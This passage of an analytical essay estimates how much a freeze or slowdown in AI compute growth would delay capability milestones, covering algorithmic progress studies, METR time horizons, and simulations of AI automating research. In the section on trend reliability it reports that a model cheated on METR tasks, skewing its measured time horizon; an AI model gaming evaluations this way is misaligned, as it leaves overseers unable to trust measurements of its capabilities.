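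In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by retraining small language models with older methods. They removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text with the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 from multiplying their separate savings. Including published estimates for better data and other untested changes brought the total to about 76x, far below the 22,000x in the 2024 paper.

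They then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the size of a typical notable model of 2023, they estimate that switching to the Transformer cut the compute needed 352-fold. In 2022, researchers also learned to divide compute better between model size and training data, which reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain.

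This matters for a freeze because a forecaster could mistake the benefits of scale for new ideas. Suppose a lab had switched to Transformers once and then only trained larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. It wouldn't grow at all when measured against an earlier Transformer. The apparent 63% growth would stop as soon as training compute stopped growing, without the lag in the Jones equation. A forecast that holds training compute flat and keeps algorithmic progress at its historical rate would then be too optimistic.

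Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

*capability = training compute × (algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller)*

If training compute is fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until their quality matches the available compute. After that, algorithmic research doesn't raise capability further until the lab gets more chips.

A freeze could also prevent labs from discovering new methods of this kind, because labs need large experiments to find out which methods work at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that an innovation that would be valuable at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas also look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

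### How much of this to believe

Ho partly agrees that scale explains the fast measured progress, but doubts that the results can be extrapolated to much larger scales. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and an earlier version of the paper extended the results to 10²³. The experiments also left out data quality and post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions.

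Better data is Ho's other main explanation. Capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 even though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain with methods that help only in larger runs. A model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

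However, better data wouldn't fully protect progress from an investment cut. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and they would have to find that money elsewhere. Distillation requires a stronger model, so it makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't extend them.

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) takes the scale argument further. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the better use of data, improvements to learning algorithms have raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. In Byrnes's view, higher estimates often count hardware gains twice. For example, a lab buys more chips, but they spend more time waiting for data, so the share of their capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%. If engineers then bring it back to 60%, the lab might call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but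 a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at full efficiency would be counting that gain twice.

One example in Byrnes's essay suggests that substantial progress is possible without larger training runs. A program called nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2, from 2019, for $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes, who stresses having no experience of training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. The last three multiply to a 100x reduction in cost over seven years, or 1.9x a year, for a model no more capable than the original.

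Most of the scale-dependent gains may also be in the past. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked the improvements made since 2017, the modern one's advantage hardly changed with size. Whitfill and colleagues likewise found that time horizons rose with training compute at about the same rate in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, which use different methods. Both results come from ordinary Transformers, though. Newer reasoning methods might depend more on scale, and Ho suspects they would have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

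Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected more compute every year. In a long freeze, labs would have more reason to look for methods that work well on the chips they already own, as university researchers do to some extent today.

### What Anthropic's small training runs show

The strongest recent evidence for the importance of software comes from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said separately that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far less.

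That limit is only five times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained about four years earlier. Fivefold annual growth would have meant a 625-fold increase. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit includes post-training, so Anthropic didn't simply move the compute to a later stage.

The word "most" allows exceptions. Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The statement also excludes Anthropic's stronger, unreleased models. If the smaller models learned from larger ones, their own training compute understates the compute needed to produce them.

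Even so, these models are evidence against the idea that most algorithmic gains require ever-larger training runs, but they are much weaker evidence that progress would continue without more experiment compute. Amazon's New Carlisle data center, built for Anthropic, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days at 40% of its capacity. Anthropic has far more compute than its final training runs need, and its spending on compute has been growing 4x a year. If experiment compute grew at the same rate and were the only research input, the Jones equation would give algorithmic progress of 3.7x a year, which is close to the usual estimates. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

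### Labs with little compute

Chinese labs offer a partial test of how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek compensated with a more efficient way of storing context, a design that activates only part of the model for each word, and lower-precision calculations.

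DeepSeek's success shows that researchers with relatively few chips can find valuable improvements. But its most effective innovations work best at large scale, and we can't tell from its final training run how much compute its experiments used. DeepSeek was also able to build on methods that richer labs had already tested. In an industry-wide freeze, every lab would lose the benefit of other labs' growing experiments, so DeepSeek's progress is weak evidence of how fast the whole field would move.

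### Why past data can't settle the question

Compute, staff and time have all increased together, so the historical record fits several explanations equally well. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, experiment compute and staff have each grown exactly 3x a year, and for simplicity set *r* to 1. Each explanation in the table then matches the past perfectly, but they give very different long-run rates for a freeze on compute:

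| What drives progress | Compute frozen, hiring continues | Compute and hiring frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 3x a year | 3x a year |
| Two thirds staff, one third experiment compute | 2.1x a year | Falls toward zero growth |
| Experiment compute alone | Falls toward zero growth | Falls toward zero growth |
| Larger training runs alone | Stops immediately | Stops immediately |

Whitfill and colleagues observe that OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates. They conclude from the Jones equation, with experiment compute as the only input, that slower compute growth would slow time-horizon growth proportionally. But the two trends alone would look the same if algorithms simply improved with time, regardless of compute.

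More detailed data from the labs would help only if their inputs, such as labor and compute, stopped rising and falling together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for tracking AI development, including compute allocation. Those figures could show how much compute goes to research, but not how much progress labs would have made with less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

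Until someone runs such an experiment, the extremes in the table look least likely. Labs spend most of their R&D compute on experiments, which would make little sense if methods improved just as fast without them. And if progress depended only on larger training runs, Anthropic could hardly have advanced the frontier with runs under 10²⁶ operations. An efficiency gain of 4x to 10x is therefore a more reasonable assumption than 27x for a three-year freeze on both compute and hiring, unless AI systems do enough of the research to make up for the staff not hired.

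## How many years of delay follow from slower compute growth?

A loss of effective compute delays a milestone by the time it takes to make up the loss. If a lab's effective compute falls behind once and then grows as fast as before, every later milestone is delayed by the same amount. If it keeps growing more slowly, the delay is longer for more distant milestones.

### A one-time shortfall

Suppose a lab's effective compute drops to 1/*k* of what it would have been, and then grows at the old rate. The lab reaches each later milestone once its effective compute has grown *k*-fold, so:

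*delay = ln(k) ÷ growth rate of effective compute*

The growth rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, which is about 2.7 for growth of 15x a year.

If an AI bust leaves labs in 2031 with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had, the delay is the time effective compute takes to triple. If effective compute is still growing 15x a year, that is five months. But growth may well have slowed by 2031 even without a bust. If training compute grows 1.4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, the delay is nine months. If algorithmic efficiency also grows only 1.4x a year, the delay is 20 months.

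Those delays include only the effect of smaller training runs. A lab with a third of the compute would also run fewer experiments, and its algorithms would eventually be about 2.8 times less efficient than otherwise (3^0.95, using the estimate of *r* for OpenAI). The total shortfall in effective compute is then 8.5x. Making that up takes nine or ten months if effective compute grows 15x a year but more than three years if it grows 2x a year, so a bust causes a much longer delay if growth is already slow.

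### A lasting slowdown

If the growth rate itself falls, all the remaining time stretches:

*delay = time remaining × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)*

If compute growth halves, a milestone that was six months away is delayed by six months, and one that was five years away is delayed by five years. If growth later returns to its original rate, every milestone after that is delayed by the same amount.

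This growing delay would be hard to see on some tests. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared a developer whose budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays flat, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They proved that the gap between the two always closes on a measure with an upper limit. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, for example, the richer developer's score levels off as it nears the maximum, and the poorer developer's score catches up.

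Time horizons have no upper limit, and they rise fast enough with compute that the gap between slower and faster compute growth never closes. A slowdown could therefore look harmless on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered, while the delay before models can do longer tasks kept growing.

### From compute growth to longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues estimate the delay from a compute slowdown by linking compute to METR's time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, through the ideas-production equation.

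From the assumption about effective compute it follows that:

*growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)*

Here ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows *r* times as fast as experiment compute. If a lab keeps the same split between training and experiments, both grow as fast as its total R&D compute, and the equation becomes:

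*growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute*

The growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of R&D compute only if ε stays constant as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does from data for 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled about every seven months and OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both growth rates and *r* were constant, ε must have been too. In that case, each doubling of the time horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute, and halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

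They estimate ε at 0.454, so each doubling of the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. With effective compute growing roughly 15x a year, time horizons would double every 6.8 months, very close to the historical trend. This match gives the model some support, because they estimated ε by comparing individual AI models rather than from the trend itself.

The weak point is the assumption that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. If algorithms instead improve 3x a year regardless of how much labs spend, halving the growth of training compute from its usual 5x a year would slow the growth of time horizons by only 30%. A milestone a year away would then slip by five months instead of twelve.

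The model also leaves out the lag between slower compute growth and slower algorithmic progress. If that lag is two or three years rather than months, the model's estimated delays to near-term milestones are too long.

### Testing the link on Llama and Qwen

To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute. If ε is constant, each family's time horizons should form a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, and the two lines should have the same slope.

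They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. A shared slope fitted them with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so larger models had less text relative to their size. The models behind METR's trend probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained a model to predict text equally well. This adjustment raised the R² to 0.949.

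Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive because it comes from only two model families. It also tests only one of their two assumptions. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so comparing them can show how the time horizon depends on training compute but not whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments.

### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute after 2030 would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

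| Milestone | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (from 2029 to 2033) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

The delays differ because some milestones are further away than others. The tasks a model completes 80% of the time are shorter than those it completes half the time, so the 80% time horizon takes longer to reach one month than the 50% horizon does. Its delay is longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slow compute growth.

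The table also roughly shows how severe the slowdown is. Going from a one-week to a one-month time horizon takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. The delay grows by two years over that stretch, so the same growth takes a little over three years on the slower path. Time horizons would therefore double about every 19 months, about 2.7 times more slowly than before. These figures are approximate because the delays are in whole years.

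A slowdown of that size is plausible for the whole industry. Under the UBS forecast for 2028, the compute that the largest cloud companies buy would grow 1.5x, compared with a recent trend of 2.5x for all AI chips. That is 2.3 times slower on a logarithmic scale.

### How much the assumptions matter

In a model without researchers, halving compute growth makes time horizons grow 50% more slowly. Including researchers in the model reduces that slowdown to 45% if staff grows 1.6x a year, and to about a third if staff keeps growing 3x a year, the past rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume.

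The assumption of a constant ε affects the delay much more. Even after the adjustment for training data, the Llama and Qwen results bend slightly at the high end, so Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which ε falls as compute rises, which improved R² from 0.949 to 0.972. With this curve, the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two, because each doubling takes a larger multiple of compute and more of the progress falls in the years of slower compute growth.

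Such a small improvement in fit doesn't justify confidence in the seven-year figure, but it does mean that the available data can't distinguish a short delay from a very long one. Whitfill and colleagues call their main results a lower bound if returns to compute diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

The historical compute data are also limited, because they cover only OpenAI and combine its tax filings with Epoch AI's estimates. Converting spending into computing operations required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. Errors in these guesses matter less if they are the same percentage every year, because the forecast depends on the growth rate of compute, not its level.

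### What has happened since

Models reached the one-week milestone in November 2026, before any slowdown, so the two-year and seven-year delays to it can no longer happen. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend from 2019 through 2025 pointed to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. A working week is about 40 hours, so models are at least one doubling, or seven months, ahead of that trend.

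Time horizons are also growing faster. According to Faisal, they now double every 3.6 months, or grow about 10x a year. Under the earlier trend, they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3x a year.

Compute growth doesn't fully explain the change. In the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, time horizons and R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate, so tenfold growth in time horizons should require roughly tenfold growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3x a year, which buys about 4.4x as much compute at recent prices. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, they should then double about every five and a half months.

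OpenAI's spending is therefore growing at least as fast as the 2025 forecast assumed for these years, but capabilities are well ahead of that forecast. If the current trend continues, models will succeed at month-long tasks half the time by about July 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 projections starts after that, so the four-year delay to this milestone would disappear.

An earlier slowdown would still cause a delay. The next table assumes that the time horizon is one week in late November 2026 and grows more slowly from January 2027. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

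| Milestone at 50% success | Doubling time before the slowdown | Date without a slowdown | Delay if growth halves | Delay if growth is 2.7 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.6 months | July 2027 | 6 months | 10 months |
| One month | 7 months | February 2028 | 13 months | 22 months |
| One year | 3.6 months | August 2028 | 19 months | 32 months |
| One year | 7 months | March 2030 | 38 months | 65 months |

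If time horizons return to their older trend, the same proportional slowdown causes about twice as long a delay, because the milestones are then twice as far away. The dates for a one-year horizon are much less certain than those for a one-month horizon, because they depend on extending the trend far beyond the tasks that models complete today.

### How reliable the trend is

METR's measurements became much less precise in 2026, as models outgrew its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least that long.

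Cheating made the problem worse. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is over four and a half doublings above the lowest, or 16 months of progress at the current rate. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should help, though Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

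The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error in the level shifts the date of every milestone by the same amount, just as a one-time shortfall does. A factor of 2.3 shifts the dates by about four months if time horizons double every 3.6 months, or eight months if they double every seven.

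Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, some doublings may be harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

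This is a problem for the claim that ε was constant from 2019 to 2025, because models passed through the easy range during those years, and part of the growth in their time horizons required little extra effective compute. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to steady again, so measurements from that range are a better basis for extrapolation than the whole history.

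AI time horizons may be much shorter on real work than METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's internal time horizon was only about 12 minutes.

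Some of that gap could come from impossible tasks. If a fifth of the requests at a given length are impossible, no model can succeed on more than 80% of them. Naam responds to this objection and to the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that is right, AI will reliably do a month of real work much later than July 2027, and a compute slowdown would delay that point by years.

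### Why time horizons sped up

Which row of the delay table applies depends on what caused the faster growth in time horizons. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. Labs greatly increased the compute they use for it after 2024. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. If it caused the faster growth, time horizons would then keep the gain but return to a slower trend, and the rows with a seven-month doubling time would be the better guide.

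Measurement noise may also account for some of the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* suggests, as one possibility, that noise has inflated the recent 50% time horizons, because they have risen faster than the 80% ones after years of rising together. If the 80% time horizon really is growing more slowly, a slowdown would delay reliable performance by more than the table shows.

If AI is speeding up AI research, that would undermine the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues more than any other explanation. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that only experiment compute matters, so extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. They accept that the model would become inaccurate once AI could drive rapid progress without more compute.

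METR has since found signs of such a speed-up at Anthropic. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3x to 3x), and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

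## What if AI already does part of the research?

A lab that loses its funding has to stop hiring, but it can still give more of its research to AI running on the chips it already has. But the AI needs compute for experiments, so it can replace growth in staff much more easily than growth in chips. Whitfill and colleagues left AI labor out of their time-horizon model. The most detailed model that includes it gives a delay of nine years for a compute freeze that starts in 2027, but only one year for a freeze that starts in 2029.

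### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading lab as AI takes over its research. The first stage, in which AI automates coding, ends at the Automated Coder milestone. In the model, AI reaches that milestone when effective compute hits a required level, which the developers first estimated from METR's time horizons. The forecast date is therefore later if the lab adds chips or staff more slowly, and earlier if AI speeds up research.

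In the second stage, AI acquires what the developers call research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a lab set up experiments faster, while better taste lets it learn more from each one, which is more useful when chips are scarce. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's. The third stage runs to superintelligence, which the developers define as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

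The developers project human staff and compute in advance and use these projections as inputs to the model. An earlier version treated labor as the only input to algorithmic progress. Adding experiment compute moved the median date for automated coding about a year later, and lower projections for compute and staff delayed it by another year. A lab with unlimited AI coders would still need chips, because in this model extra coding labor alone can raise research effort (the combined input of labor and experiment compute) at most 15-fold.

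Better research taste might do more. Once AI has automated all research, its taste improves as its algorithms do, but new ideas also get harder to find. In the median case the second effect is stronger, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations each doubling takes less time than the last, so a lab that had automated all its research could keep accelerating without buying more chips.

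The developers base only some of the parameters on data and call the rest intuitive guesses. They trust the model's forecasts of the later stages less than its forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive.

### Freezing compute in 2027 or in 2029

In 2026, one of the model's developers used it to simulate a stop in the growth of experiment and training compute, with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameter settings:

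| | Compute keeps growing | Flat from January 2027 | Flat from January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Time from there to superintelligence | 1.33 years | well over 5 years | 4 years |
| Superintelligence | 2031 | after 2044 | early 2035 |

The developer had worked out the nine-year delay by hand before running the simulation. Experiment compute is growing about 3x a year and human staff about 2x. If AI has not taken over the research by 2030, the model projects that these rates will have slowed to about 2x and 1.5x. From interviews and surveys, the team estimates that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5x. A hundred times as much coding labor raises it only 2x, which the developer increased to 3x to allow for staff who do more than write code. Growth in research effort per year is then:

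*from experiment compute: 2.5^log₁₀(2 to 3) = 1.3x to 1.55x*

*from staff: 3^(½ × log₁₀(1.5 to 2)) = 1.1x to 1.2x*

With typical values of 1.4x for experiment compute and 1.15x for the other factor, experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale (log 1.4 ÷ (log 1.4 + log 1.15)).

If compute stops growing, research effort therefore grows at 30% of its normal rate. Algorithmic progress gradually slows toward 30% too, and the developer estimated that it would average about half its normal rate over the first 12 years. Training compute, which normally contributes about as much to overall progress as algorithms do, stops contributing immediately. Overall progress would then average about a quarter of its normal rate, so the roughly three years that remained until the Automated Coder become about 12.

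A freeze in 2029 would start 1.2 years before the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive. Algorithmic progress would hardly slow in that time, so the lab would lose little more than the contribution of larger training runs. If progress ran at half speed, the 1.2 years would become 2.4, close to the 2.2 years in the simulation. The lab would also have four to nine times as much experiment compute as in January 2027, and AI would already be doing much more of its coding.

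The later freeze causes most of its delay after coding is automated. Progress at a lab with practically unlimited coders depends mainly on how many experiments it can run, and the step to superintelligence takes three times as long as it would with growing compute. The freeze delays the Automated Coder by one year and superintelligence by almost four. The developer thinks the second figure is slightly too low, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip research, which would presumably help a lab that was still buying chips.

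### Which column fits a freeze that starts now

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect these milestones earlier than the simulations assumed. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave median forecasts for the Automated Coder of mid-2028 from Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. Both had moved their dates more than a year earlier in three months, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected.

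Their August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. It included a simple calculation that doesn't use time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated that the gain in engineers' speed (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 in August (a 2x speedup) to 19 (the Automated Coder's 20x speedup) in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, reaching 19 in spring 2028. Brendan Halstead was less confident, giving the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Halstead also noted that the AI Futures Project had not updated the model's compute projections since December 2025, and expected more capital spending than the projections included.

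A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for a later milestone, AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was less than two and a half years away, which means before early 2029. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a policy, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments didn't intervene.

The most recent forecasts, from November, put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. By the project's definition, such a system must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so the Automated Coder would arrive by the end of 2027. A freeze starting in January 2027 would then come a year or less before that milestone, as the 2029 freeze does in the simulation, and would delay it by about a year at most. The nine-year delay would apply only if these forecasts were several years too early.

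### Why flat spending does less damage

Both simulations hold compute flat, which is much harsher than flat spending. If companies only stopped raising their budgets, installed compute would still grow about 1.9x in the first year and eventually 1.4x a year. Putting those rates into the developer's hand calculation gives the growth in research effort as a share of normal, before counting any extra help from AI:

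| Scenario | Hiring continues | Hiring stops |
|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, first year | 83% | 54% |
| Flat spending, long run | 57% | 28% |
| Flat compute | about 30% | 0% |

The simulations stopped only the growth of compute, but a real funding crisis would probably slow hiring too, so the right-hand column is the closer match.

AI could make up for the missing staff fairly easily, because a year of hiring adds only 10% to 20% to research effort. Replacing a year's growth in experiment compute with labor alone would be much harder. By the same estimates, the lab's total labor, human and AI, would have to grow about 4x a year on top of its usual growth. Labor might grow that fast for a few years while AI coders are improving quickly, but the model's 15-fold limit would eventually stop it.

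### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa built a simpler model at METR partly because the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, depends so heavily on time horizons. A single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its first equation adds automation to the ideas-production equation:

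*growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (staff ÷ share of tasks not automated)^α × compute^ζ ÷ (efficiency already reached)^β*

The first bracket grows as automation frees the staff to concentrate on the remaining tasks. The second equation sets how much AI automates:

*automated share ÷ remaining share = (effective compute ÷ E)^v*

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads as models improve. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Labor gets 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labor and compute (α ÷ (α + ζ)). Kwa also assumes that β is between 0.3 and 1 and that algorithmic efficiency initially grows 5x a year. Kwa based these ranges on other models and conversations with researchers, and calls them educated guesses.

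The model already assumes that compute growth will slow. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and 2x in 2030, and its growth then declines to 1.25x a year by 2058. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10% a year after that. Kwa's median date of 2032 for 99% automation therefore doesn't require the current boom to last.

Kwa varied each parameter in turn and found that β and v affect the date most. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Changing v alone moves the median past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than 37 times as much effective compute. Labor's share of the weight makes little difference, because automation and chip purchases both raise research effort quickly.

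A freeze would remove the growth from chip purchases, and Kwa didn't test one. The equations can be solved with each parameter at the middle of its range. If compute follows Kwa's path, AI automates 99% of research in early 2033, close to the published median. The effect of freezing compute in January 2027, with staff still growing as Kwa assumes, is severe:

| | Kwa's compute path | Flat from January 2027 |
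|---|---|---|
| Automated share in January 2030 | 94% | 77% |
| Date of 90% automation | 2029 | 2040s |
| Date of 99% automation | 2033 | over a century later |

The lab would be about two years behind by January 2030 and fall further behind every year after that. Compute has more than three quarters of the weight at these settings, and human staff hardly grows after 2029. Kwa also made the model deliberately conservative by assuming that AI never automates everything and never develops better research taste than people. These assumptions matter little while compute is growing fast, but in a permanent freeze they leave the lab with almost no source of growth. The results for the first few years are more believable than the century-long result.

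### Can labor replace compute?

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both assume that a lab can partly replace compute with labor. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with the following formula, here with equal weights and today's levels set to 1:

*pace of research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

If ρ is 0, which is Kwa's assumption, enough labor can speed up research without limit even if compute is fixed. If ρ is negative, there is a maximum speed, however many AI researchers the lab has and however clever they are:

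| ρ | Maximum speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.4 | 6x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
| −0.1 | about 1,000x |
| 0 | no maximum |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a shortage of compute could stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They cited a study of US factories that implies a ρ of about −0.4 for labor and machinery.

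Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factory data are a poor guide to AI research. They show what happens when a factory hires perhaps twice as many workers, while automation could increase research labor by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one.

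Davidson also argued that research depends on experiments rather than on compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though labs have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is evidence against the possible objection that only experiments near that size matter, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute they need.

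Davidson concluded that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would become a serious limit only after labor increased about 100,000-fold. Even so, Forethought gave only a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu later studied this question by estimating the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If the labs had needed labor and compute in fixed proportions, they would have spent a growing share of their budgets on staff, whose relative price was rising. They didn't, which suggests that one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that labor can replace compute without limit.

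The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet labs spent more on them, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. The new estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

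Whitfill and Wu lean toward the second version, but with little confidence. They had data from only four firms, and because labs rarely disclose their research compute, they assumed it was a constant multiple of training compute. If that ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

If compute were frozen, AI researchers could make up for the missing chips if the elasticity is 2.58, but couldn't help at all if it is zero. In the second case, algorithmic progress would slow just as it would if the lab had stopped hiring.

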